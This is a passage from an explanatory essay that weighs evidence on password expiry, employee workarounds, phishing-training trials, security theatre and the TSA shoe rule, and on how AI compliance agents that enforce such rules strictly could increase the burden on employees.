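The argument is hardest to apply to employees. Inglesant and Sasse point out that a stolen password at work can expose student records or details of staff benefits, doing harm far beyond the employee's own lost time. If each of the 8,000 yearly password changes at the 2,000-person company takes five minutes, counting the occasional lockout, the changes take about 670 hours a year. If a stolen password wastes only ten hours of its owner's time, expiry must prevent 67 thefts a year to save as much time as it uses. If one theft can lead to a break-in that loses the company 5,000 hours of work, preventing one such theft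 every seven years is enough.

So the result depends heavily on rare, expensive break-ins and on how often expiry stops them. The bank customer could ignore such losses because the bank paid for them. But an employer pays for both the break-ins and the staff time spent preventing them, so it has good reason to do the calculation that Herley says advice-givers leave out.

### Shadow security

Employees who find a security rule unworkable may still try to protect information in their own way. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the US and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled mattered, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But when they thought they couldn't follow the official policy and still do their jobs, many devised their own security measures,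 usually without the security department's knowledge, a practice the researchers call "shadow security".

| What employees did | How many reported it | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote down passwords they rarely used | 37 | Too many separate logins to remember |
| Used colleagues' accounts | 13 | New accounts took too long to set up |
| Kept copies of shared files on their own laptops | 12 | The remote connection was slow or unreliable |
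| Used other unapproved methods to get blocked work done | 43 | Security controls stopped legitimate tasks |

One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. He received access when he was about to leave. A security department that saw only the shared logins might have ordered more training, which would not have shortened the wait. Another employee said colleagues had taught him to get blocked documents through the company's filters by asking the sender to change the file extension.

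Kirlappos and colleagues therefore advise organisations to learn from workarounds rather than just suppress them. They warn that a lack of complaints doesn't mean a control is working. Eight of the employees said they had reported security problems and felt ignored. If an organisation ignores reports, workarounds may be its only sign that a rule is failing, and software that blocked every workaround could remove that sign too.

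A workaround shows that a rule is hard to follow, but not that evidence is against it. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because he didn't have an encrypted one, and deleted them afterwards. Deleting a file doesn't reliably erase it, so the files were less protected than he probably thought. The encryption rule was sound, and the company could have fixed the problem by handing out encrypted sticks. Outdated rules can produce no visible workaround, because someone who changes their password from Summer1 to Summer2 has fully complied with the expiry rule.

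The numbers in the table don't reliably show how common each practice was. The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, and the interviewers did not press them to admit breaking rules, so the true figures could well be higher. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for not complying. But Sasse co-authored all four main studies of employees described so far, and all four rely largely on what people said about their own behaviour.

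### Does phishing training work?

Researchers have tested phishing training more rigorously, by assigning employees to it at random. Employers commonly provide this training as a yearly online security course or as "embedded" training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. The US health department recommends both for medium and large healthcare organisations. According to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, insurers and regulators often require practices such as the yearly course, even though little public scientific evidence supports them.

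Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Some of those who clicked saw a page of advice with an optional exercise, while a control group got no training. The trained employees were more likely than the control group to fall for later emails. Asking employees to report suspicious emails worked better. Their reports allowed fast detection of new phishing campaigns, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over long periods.

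The larger hospital trial found a small benefit from training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, which sent them fake phishing emails in eight months of 2023. The hospital system had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups received either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

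On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for factors including the email's content and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval: 5% to 14%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the email's content mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password message, compared with 30.8% for a fake notice of a change to vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

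At the 2,000-person company, a reduction of 1.7 points would mean 34 fewer clicks per phishing email, while an email as tempting as the vacation notice would still get about 600. An employer can also easily misjudge its programme because some emails are much more tempting than others. If it sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate will fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody has learned anything.

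Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the yearly security course and whether they clicked on phishing links. Those who had last completed it more than a year earlier did about as well as those who had finished it in the past month. This part of the study was not randomised, and it compared recent training with older training, not with no training. The course would also show this pattern if its benefit lasted for years, but that is unlikely because earlier studies found that the benefit of training faded within months.

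Embedded training does so little partly because people hardly look at it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. In the interactive groups, employees who had completed an exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who had not. For static pages, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither figure shows what the lessons caused, because people chose whether to finish and only those who clicked repeatedly could complete several lessons.

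Proofpoint, the company whose training platform the hospital used, replied that the results were predictable from research on how people learn, and offered advice on doing better. Because it sells this kind of training, it has an interest in blaming the design instead of the idea, but the trial doesn't rule out its view. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the trial's researchers, limit their negative verdict to training "as deployed". A better course might work, but an employer that buys the usual one because a rule requires it shouldn't count on the same benefits.

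Other results give only limited support to anti-phishing training. In a poster, Rozema and Davis (2025) reported a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, in which interactive training raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37% over the control group. Yet they called their full paper *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study that Lain also worked on, found that forcing training on the employees most likely to click did not help, and that they lacked attention more than knowledge. According to Ho and colleagues, training in that study did reduce clicks slightly, but no more than an email warning people about the consequences of failing again.

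The case against phishing training therefore differs from the case against password expiry. The best trial found that training helps a little, so the main objection is that it gives poor value for the time and money. Judging how poor requires knowing how much harm a click causes, which the trials did not measure. A click on a simulated link is not a break-in. In a real attack, a good email filter may block the message before it arrives, or a second login factor may stop the attacker after someone has clicked.

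Few researchers have looked at actual security incidents. Ho and colleagues cite one study that did, in which Kweon and colleagues found that, among 7,089 Korean organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This is the best evidence on the defenders' side because it measures incidents, the outcome that matters. But organisations that train more probably also spend more on other defences, so the correlation doesn't establish whether the training or the other defences prevented incidents.

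## Why do doubtful rules stay in force, and is security theatre ever worth having?

The case against password expiry is stronger than the case against phishing training. Many organisations still require passwords to expire, although NIST has advised against it since 2017 and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) since 2020.

### How far organisations have followed the advice

Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 colleges and universities in the US and Canada as of May 2025. Of these, 27% required everyone to change passwords regularly, another 10% required it of some people, such as staff or those without a second login factor, and 13% recommended it. The most common interval was a year. Composition rules were more widespread, and 46% of institutions imposed them on everyone.

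The true shares across higher education may well be higher. The researchers picked institutions near the top of national rankings, which can probably afford more security staff, and they could count only rules published online. But some institutions may not enforce their written policies. The researchers asked 100 IT departments to confirm the findings, and only four gave a useful answer.

Websites have also been slow to change their password rules. In *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022) tested the sign-up rules of 120 of the most popular sites, though not whether passwords expired. Only 13% of the sites followed all the practices that researchers recommend. The team tried 40 very common passwords, and 71 sites accepted all of them. Of the 120 sites, 45% imposed composition rules, but only 25% blocked at least half of the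 common passwords.

*Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) covers many more sites. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology used software to create accounts automatically and assessed over 20,000 websites, according to Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985*. Only 12% to 28% of sites had blocklists, depending on their popularity, and 42% still followed an old guideline. But many sites had hardly any rules, and 12% accepted single-character passwords.

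More recently, NordPass, which sells a password manager, examined the 1,000 most visited websites, and TechRadar reports that only 1% met its standard for best practice. That standard includes an outdated requirement for a mix of character types, so a site that followed NIST would fail. A company that added the requirement to score better would be adopting a rule that the evidence doesn't support.

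The German figures are the most informative because they cover the years before and after the official advice changed. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023) compares a 2019 survey with three later ones by Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues. In 2019, 72% of participants described a policy that included password expiry, and in 2023, 35% did. When the researchers asked about expiry directly in 2023, the figure rose to 45%, because some people had left it out of their descriptions. The paper's conclusion compares the 72% with the 45%, which understates the fall, since a direct question would probably have raised the 2019 figure too.

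So the new advice roughly halved the practice in three years. The samples were small, with 54 participants in 2019 and 80 different ones in 2023. All of them came through the BSI's own newsletter, so they should have heard about the change early. Yet a quarter of those surveyed in late 2020 did not know that the advice had changed eight months before.

### Who still asks for password changes

Gerlitz and colleagues also asked why companies kept expiry. In 2023, 36 participants answered, and these were the main reasons:

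| Reason for keeping expiry | Participants |
|---|---|
| It improves security | 17 |
| Official requirements | 5 |
| The chief executive or internal policy demands it | 4 |
| No other method is in place yet | 4 |
| Customers demand it | 3 |
| It is best practice, or the BSI recommends it | 2 |

The largest group believed in the rule. About half of the 17 gave only a vague reason, such as that expiry adds "some security". Others worried that employees reuse their work password on a site that criminals later break into. That concern is reasonable, and expiry does stop an attacker who tries only the exact stolen password.

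Old beliefs last partly because old advice stays in circulation. Klemmer and colleagues found that developers consult online material that rarely includes recommendations from research or official bodies. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) reports that every 1 February, numerous media outlets still urge people to change their passwords.

Some organisations know the current advice and reject it. One university in the study by Apthorpe and colleagues explains on its website why it is introducing regular password changes when they are "no longer considered best-practice". It argues that expiry limits how long an attacker can use a compromised account, and it chose an interval longer than 90 days.

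Other standards are a further obstacle. Some of the German participants pointed to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments. Until March 2024, businesses could still use a version that required new passwords every 90 days without exception. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, keeps the 90-day rule only for accounts whose only login factor is a password. For those accounts, a business may instead use software that continually assesses each account's security and grants or refuses access accordingly.

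A business that must meet both NIST's standard and the card industry's therefore needs either a second factor or the assessment software. Until NIST's 2025 edition, it could instead keep password expiry. But many people probably remember only that "PCI requires 90 days". AWS's ready-made check, which cites the card standard, tests the number of days but not whether the account has a second factor.

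Auditors, customers and executives can keep a rule in force after the security team has stopped supporting it. One German participant, whose company was dropping password expiry, wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." In another company, the chief executive insisted on expiry against the security department's advice. There is less evidence about insurers. They often require yearly security training, but Gerlitz and colleagues do not list them among the main reasons companies keep expiry. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that insurers could even push organisations towards current standards.

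Apthorpe and colleagues find the persistence of password expiry puzzling, because dropping it saves work for both users and IT staff. But the person who has to sign the new policy would get little credit for the time saved and could be blamed for a later break-in. At the 2,000-person company, expiry takes about 670 hours a year, or 20 minutes per employee, and few people would notice getting 20 minutes back. Suppose the chance of a serious break-in through a stolen password is 5% each year, with or without expiry. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such break-in is about 40%. A head of security who has kept expiry can say the break-in happened despite the usual precautions, while one who has dropped it will be asked why.

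Fear of blame was not among the main reasons participants gave, though people may be reluctant to admit it in a survey. Nobody seems to have measured how often it decides whether a rule stays in force.

### A claim that no event can disprove

Removing a security rule is also hard to defend because, as *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues, no observation can disprove the claim that the rule is necessary for security.

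To say that a measure such as password expiry is necessary for security is to say that every system that will never suffer a break-in uses it. To disprove this, someone would have to find a system that lacks the measure and will never suffer a break-in, and nobody can observe that a break-in will never happen. For example, Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but a believer in longer passwords can always reply that the break-in has not happened yet.

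A single break-in at a system with the measure, however, disproves the claim that the measure is sufficient, because that claim means everything in *X* is also in *Y*. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims through such counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories should be developed. Herley argues that counterexamples correct mistakes in only one direction, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no number of years without one can justify removing it.

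Measures therefore pile up, sometimes until nobody can follow them all. Using a different strong password for every account stops a theft at one site from affecting another. But someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of π.

Most defenders of expiry make the milder claim that it improves security. Suppose a study compares organisations with and without expiry and finds no difference in break-ins. Herley lists several ways to explain the result away. Expiry may be a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, just as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference.

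The last excuse is often true. Suppose thieves take over 1% of accounts a year without expiry and 0.5% with it. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the 2,000-person company could not test the rule on its own staff. If expiry reduced the rate only to 0.9%, each group would need about 150,000 people.

Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions in which the measure should make an observable difference. For password expiry, such a claim would be that an attacker who has an old password, and no other way in, cannot find the new one. Zhang and colleagues tested almost exactly this claim at the University of North Carolina and found it false for a large share of accounts. Evidence can therefore count against a rule once its defenders say how it is supposed to work.

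The critics' claim that expiry makes organisations less secure also lacks a direct test, because nobody has compared break-ins with and without expiry. The best argument for dropping it is the time and effort it takes. Herley notes that an unnecessary measure does little lasting damage if most of the effort comes once, at the start, but that the waste can become very large when people have to repeat it. It would therefore make sense to demand better evidence for a rule that interrupts 2,000 people every quarter than for a setting that an administrator changes once.

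### Schneier's case for and against theatre

A rule that does little for security may still be worth having for the way it makes people feel. Security theatre means measures that make people feel or look secure while doing little to make them so. The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, which treats every security measure as a trade-off between the protection it gives and what people give up for it. He told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that he coined the term specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports.

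Schneier later softened his position. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes his visit to a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the exit. About 233 babies had been abducted from US hospitals and elsewhere in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one in 145 babies died in infancy. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers. He approved because the mothers' fear was far greater than the risk, and a cheap bracelet brought that fear closer to the actual risk.

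He says much the same about the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced after some poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner can get round it with a syringe, but the packaging calmed a fear that was out of proportion to the danger. Theatre can also protect against lawsuits. A hospital without bracelets might lose a case because the jury sympathised with a distraught mother, even if the statistics supported the hospital.

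Schneier approves of some security theatre but still thinks it is usually a bad trade-off, because it takes money, time and attention and can leave people feeling safer than they are. He judges a measure by whether it brings the feeling of security closer to the reality.

Other writers have argued that security experts have to accept the demand for theatre. Replying to a later Schneier essay, Mother Jones (2009) said that the public will always want a response to terrorism and politicians will always supply one, so experts should try to make effective measures appealing enough to compete with theatre. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on one of his talks, says that making people feel secure may be part of a security professional's job.

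Password expiry does badly on Schneier's test. Most people who have to follow it find it a nuisance, and it doesn't calm an exaggerated fear among them. It reassures managers, auditors and customers more than it should. A manager who believes that a stolen password stops working within 90 days may see less need to pay for a second factor.

### Deterrence, trust and coordination

Defenders of visible security measures often argue that such measures deter attacks. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation quoted by Rahmanan, points out that hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced screening for all passengers. Rahmanan notes that screening alone cannot explain the drop. Price also says that deterrence is difficult to measure, since nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. He is right, but one could use the same argument to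 defend any measure, including a useless one.

A measure can deter attackers only if they know about it and expect it to make an attack harder or riskier. A hijacker who sees a checkpoint risks arrest on the spot. Someone guessing passwords from another country doesn't face that risk and usually can't tell whether the passwords expire. If the attacker knows they do, perhaps because a university has published its policy, he may mainly learn to try Summer2 after Summer1. A second authentication factor is a better deterrent because the attacker encounters it at the login page and has to get past it.

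The argument from trust is that people need to feel confident in a service before they will use it, even if what reassures them is mostly for show. Three of the German participants kept password expiry because customers required it, and keeping a contract that would otherwise be lost is a real benefit. But this kind of trust is fragile, because a customer who learns that NIST now forbids the practice may wonder what else in the company's security is out of date. Staff attitudes matter too, and Adams and Sasse found that awkward rules lowered employees' respect for security in general.

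Schneier's point about lawsuits may also weaken. A company with a 90-day rule could once tell a court that it followed standard practice, but the other side's lawyer can now cite NIST's ban.

Coordination is a better reason to keep an outdated rule for a while. When many organisations use the same rule, they can check one another easily, and even an arbitrary number works if everyone knows it. Suppose the 2,000-person company has 50 business customers, and each asks in a yearly questionnaire whether passwords expire within 90 days. Answering "yes" takes a second, but explaining a "no" may take two hours per customer, or 100 hours a year in all.

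That is still much less than the 670 hours a year that password expiry takes, and many of the explanations would be needed only once. The company should therefore drop the rule unless it expects to lose a customer over it. Coordination also requires an agreed rule, and there is no longer one for passwords because NIST now forbids the expiry that other bodies still require.

The coordination argument is therefore mainly about how to retire a rule. A company that drops password expiry on its own has to explain itself to every customer, whereas the card industry or a large customer can change its requirement once for everyone who follows it. Until then, a company may have good reason to keep complying, even if it would not have written the rule itself.

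Forced password changes can also serve purposes other than stopping thieves. One German participant's company used expiry to get rid of passwords stored with old hashing algorithms. That is a sensible reason to make everyone change their password once, but not every 90 days.

### How the US retired its airport shoe rule

In July 2025 the US government stopped requiring airline passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints, a rule that Schneier regards as theatre. In 2001 a passenger had tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. The requirement began in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reports a large exception from 2013 onwards for passengers who joined TSA PreCheck, which costs about $78 for five years and involves a background check.

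Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security and so in charge of the TSA, announced the end of the rule on 8 July 2025. The press release, TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more hospitality and shorter waits. Noem also credited new technology and several layers of screening. *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reports that she said the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport and was "fully confident" in it.

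The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, came to a different conclusion. In undercover tests, investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives through checkpoints. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the inspector general alerted Noem's office in August 2025 and completed a classified report in November. The inspector general found that many of the full-body scanners could not effectively detect threats hidden in shoes. Senator Tammy Duckworth's press release *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy* quotes the finding that the change "created a new security vulnerability in the system".

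Hardly anyone could examine this evidence. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the leadership of the TSA, which would have had to fix the problem. Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all of the report's recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

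Critics blamed Noem even though there had been no attack. In February 2026, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee condemned her for putting politics ahead of safety (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation's Aviation Security*, 2026). By April, Duckworth was demanding that the department bring the rule back (WTOP, 2026). A head of security who is thinking of dropping password expiry could easily draw the wrong lesson and leave every old rule in place.

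If the audit is right, X-raying shoes separately covered a gap in the body scanners, so the rule was probably not pure theatre, although Schneier was still saying in November 2026 that taking off shoes "doesn't make us any safer". The audit does not establish that shoe removal was worth the trouble, because it tested what an attacker could get past the scanners and, as Herley points out, much that can happen never does. PreCheck members kept their shoes on for twelve years before the change, but their background checks make them a poor guide to other passengers.

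NIST retired its password rules much more openly, with public drafts and published reasons. The homeland security department had a better excuse for secrecy, since a list of what its scanners miss would help a bomber. That excuse doesn't apply to password policy because, as Apthorpe and colleagues argue, a well-designed login system stays secure even if everyone knows its rules.

A company can still repeat the department's apparent mistake of removing a measure before its replacement works. The BSI tells companies that drop expiry to look for signs of compromised accounts instead, such as simultaneous logins from two places. Of the 66 participants who told Gerlitz and colleagues about such checks in 2023, 25 said their companies had no technical means to run them. Some lacked the time or money, and others found the tools too complicated or had trouble with false alarms. If one of those companies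 turned expiry off, a thief who already had a password could keep using it until somebody happened to notice.

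## What changes when an agent does the enforcing?

Organisations that keep outdated rules have often enforced them imperfectly, because chasing people takes time and administrators have other work. Agents largely remove that limit. Whether this helps depends on who carried most of the burden, the staff who enforce the rule or the people who have to comply with it.

### What compliance agents do in late 2026

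Most descriptions of these products come from the companies that sell them. In IT Security Guru's *Agentic Compliance Without Control Risks Scaling the Problems it Aims to Solve* (2026), Matt Cooper, who leads customer trust work at the compliance software company Vanta, says that agents collect audit evidence, match a company's controls to each standard's requirements, and answer customers' security questionnaires. He says they also find gaps and recommend fixes, but people approve anything that carries more than a trivial risk. Vanta's own survey found that 80% of teams use agents for defence or plan to, and that 61% of organisations think their use of agents is outpacing their understanding. The first figure includes teams that only plan to use agents, and Vanta has an interest in showing a growing market.

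Another vendor, RegScale, promotes "compliance as code", or building automatic checks into software testing and release. Hovendon (2026), in *AI in GRC*, writes that AI can compare a company's code with its compliance requirements in near real time. Hovendon works in RegScale's marketing department, but warns that "AI makes things fail faster" and would leave the final evaluation to people.

Scott (2026), writing as the head of a security team, gives a more modest customer's account in *Security theater is expensive*. Platforms such as Vanta and Drata already pull much of the evidence from source systems, but Scott's team still does a lot of work by hand before the auditor arrives. In May 2026, the team's plans to use AI for access reviews, staff training and risk assessments were at the research stage.

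The agent at the 2,000-person company locks people out without asking anyone, so it has more freedom than Cooper recommends. But ordinary software has long locked people out when their passwords expire. Agents mainly extend enforcement to places such software doesn't reach, because they can read documents, write to people who are late and work across systems that share no central setting.

Human approval may also be less thorough in practice than vendors suggest. Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. These teams may be careless in other ways too, so the missing checks may not explain the fines.

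### Cheaper checks, same burden

The yearly cost of enforcing a rule is roughly:

total cost = checks × (cost of checking + burden on those checked)

Automation reduces the time an enforcer spends on each check, which makes it tempting to check more. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) make this argument about policing in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, where they expect automation to encourage more surveillance and punishment. If complying with each check takes people as much time and effort as before, the total burden on them grows with the number of checks.

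Invented figures for the 2,000-person company illustrate this. Suppose each password change takes an employee ten minutes, twice the earlier estimate, to allow for updating phones and for failed logins while the employee learns the new password. Four changes a year for 2,000 people make 8,000 changes, or about 1,333 hours. Before the company had an agent, its administrators got employees to make only 60% of those changes, which took 800 hours. The other 40% were for systems outside the central login or accounts that someone had marked as never expiring.

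Suppose also that administrators spent five minutes on each change they enforced, and that the agent needs three seconds of human attention per change.

| | Administrators enforce | Agent enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Password changes a year | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Cost of checking | 400 hours | 7 hours |
| Burden on employees | 800 hours | 1,333 hours |
| Total | 1,200 hours | 1,340 hours |

The security department saves 393 hours and will probably call the project a success. Employees lose another 533 hours, but that is only about 16 minutes each, too little for most of them to complain about. The total time spent has gone up, though it would have gone down if administrators had been spending more than about seven minutes on each change.

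The agent also reduces the work that stricter rules create for the department that sets them. Monthly password changes would take employees 4,000 hours a year. Human enforcement would take administrators another 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job, and somebody would have objected. The agent reduces the department's time to 20 hours.

The formula leaves out the benefit of the rule. Cheaper checking helps only if each check prevents more harm than it causes the person checked. Otherwise, every extra check is a loss, even when checking is free. Password expiry checks probably cause more harm than they prevent. But many checks don't burden anyone. For example, an agent can test every hour whether a laptop's disk is encrypted without the owner noticing, at almost no cost to the company.

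### One speed limit, many programs

Before software can enforce a rule, someone has to turn its wording into exact instructions. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2016) tested how much this step matters. They gave 52 programmers the speed limits and recorded speeds from a real commute of about an hour, and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks.

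The researchers asked one group to write ticketing programs that followed the letter of the law and another to write programs that followed its intent. Crootof (2019) reports in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that, for the same trip, the "letter" programs issued 498 tickets on average and the "intent" programs issued 1.5. Hartzog and colleagues add that the route had at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

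The "letter" programmers also disagreed with one another. Their ticket counts had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 453, almost as large as the average. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, results across the whole experiment ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The speed limit didn't specify whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, how much to allow for sensor error, whether to ignore small excesses or how long to wait between tickets, so the programmers had to decide. The car even broke the limit on hills when its cruise control was set to the legal speed.

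A 90-day password rule has similar gaps. Suppose an employee with accounts on five systems comes back from leave ten days after her password expired. An agent that checks every system daily could record 50 violations, one, or none, depending on how somebody worded its instructions. Most administrators would see that she had been on leave and ask her to change her password.

Shay and colleagues recommended detailed specifications and rigorous testing. Adding a legal expert to the team may not be enough. In a later experiment, *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to write software that would tell people how part of the US bankruptcy code applied to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even these pairs mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not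 notice their errors.

Both experiments used students, and neither tested an AI agent. An agent that reads a policy in ordinary language doesn't have to reduce it to a formula first, so it could take the rule's purpose into account. It might still be stricter than a person. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared decisions about a road accident and found that GPT followed the law more often than human judges did.

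### Leniency that nobody wrote down

Enforcing a rule to the letter can amount to changing it. Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and that officers would use their judgement. Ars Technica reports that police officers usually tolerate driving 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. At the 2,000-person company, an administrator might give the payroll team three extra days at the end of the month without asking anyone. The written policy doesn't mention those three days, so an agent that works from the policy won't allow them.

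Designers can build leniency into a system if they know about it. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) points out that many speed cameras fine only drivers who are several miles per hour over the limit. The paper's main example is the system Major League Baseball developed to judge whether a pitch passes through the strike zone, an area over home plate that the rulebook defines clearly. Automating this one rule took the league seven years.

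The first version of the automated strike zone, in 2019, followed the rulebook and treated the zone as a three-dimensional box. Players complained, especially about curveballs that dropped through a corner of the box. These were strikes under the rulebook, but umpires hardly ever called them. The league eventually kept this unwritten exception by replacing the box with a flat plane at the middle of the plate, which made the system less likely to call those pitches strikes. Even then, only 8% of players and coaches wanted the machine to make every call. Most preferred a human umpire whose calls teams could challenge a limited number of times, and the league adopted that version.

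This solution is harder to apply to compliance rules. The baseball league can write a tolerance into its own rules, but a company often has to satisfy somebody else's standard. The administrator's three extra days left no record, but if the company writes them into the agent's instructions, they become a documented departure from policy that an auditor can find. The company would then need a formal exception for something that used to require only common sense, and strict enforcement is less work.

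### Enforcers who no longer feel the cost

Administrators who spend 400 hours a year enforcing a pointless rule have a good reason to complain about it. They also understand the rule and often know who could change it. Once an agent cuts those hours to seven, the people best placed to object have little reason to.

Scott's plan shows how this can happen in a well-run department. Scott would abolish controls that neither reduce risk nor meet a requirement, shrink the ones that the team overdoes, and automate those that an outside requirement forces it to keep. The plan would eliminate useless work that takes up people's time, but fully automated theatre "stops competing for capacity" and can stay for as long as the requirement does. This makes sense for Scott's team, but if every security team did the same, standards bodies would hear fewer complaints from the experts whose opinions they are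 most likely to respect.

Employees still feel the burden but have less influence. An agent that closes every gap also removes their workarounds, which are a sign that the rule is failing. But Hartzog and colleagues expect people to defy a machine more readily than a police officer, so agents may provoke new workarounds.

Crootof worries that building a rule into software gives it a "new kind of permanency", because updating it takes money and technical work, and people come to see the system's limits as natural. Human judges learn and eventually retire, but a program stays the same until somebody changes it. The AWS check that still cites an old benchmark for its 90-day limit fits this description. The argument is weaker for an agent that rereads the policy each time it runs, because editing the policy changes what the agent does, and the difficulty is then getting someone to edit it.

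To prevent such effects, Hartzog and colleagues propose deliberately keeping some inefficiency by having people stay involved in one stage of enforcement when another becomes automatic. The company's agent could list expired passwords, for example, and leave the lockouts to an administrator. This would preserve the leniency and the complaints. But at five minutes for each of 8,000 changes, administrators would spend about 667 hours a year, more than they did before the company had an agent.

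### What a clean record proves

With the agent in charge, the company's audit file shows 8,000 password changes due and 8,000 made. This shows only that people followed the rule, though a manager could easily take it as evidence that the rule works. Scott makes a similar complaint about automated audit evidence, much of which consists of screenshots and sign-offs that don't show whether a control is working: "The collection got automated, but the signal didn't." Cooper concedes that AI can speed up security theatre if a company simply adds it to static checklists.

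Full enforcement also removes a useful comparison, because every account now follows the rule. When administrators enforced the rule on only 60% of accounts, the company could have checked whether thieves broke into the other 40% more often. The result would have been rough, since the two groups differed in other ways and the company is small.

Nobody seems to have measured how a company's security or its employees' time is affected when an agent takes over enforcing a compliance rule. The argument that agents increase the burden of outdated rules therefore rests on arithmetic and comparisons with other kinds of enforcement.

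The closest comparison is US trucking, where the law limits drivers' working hours to reduce accidents caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, until the Department of Transportation required electronic devices that are hard to manipulate. The department predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

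Compliance improved considerably. Supply Chain Dive reports that the share of inspections that found hours violations fell from 6% before the requirement to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MH&L News, reports that the most serious violations fell by more than half. But the number of accidents did not fall, and unsafe driving such as speeding increased, especially among small firms and drivers who own their trucks. Drivers who could no longer work more hours than they recorded may have tried to cover the same distance in less time.

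An official who looked only at the violation figures would have called the devices a success. Other changes in trucking may have affected the accident figures, and a logging device is much simpler than an agent. The limit on hours may also be a good rule. But if better compliance can fail to produce the expected benefit even when a rule is sensible, a low violation count is poor evidence that a doubtful rule works.

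Speed cameras in Montgomery County, Maryland, had better results. CDC's *MV PICCS Intervention* describes an evaluation seven and a half years after the county introduced them. On roads with cameras, average speeds were lower than on similar roads without them, and crashes were less likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Automatic enforcement can do good when it changes the behaviour that causes the harm. The evaluators could see this benefit because they examined crashes as well as speeds.

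### The case for automating theatre

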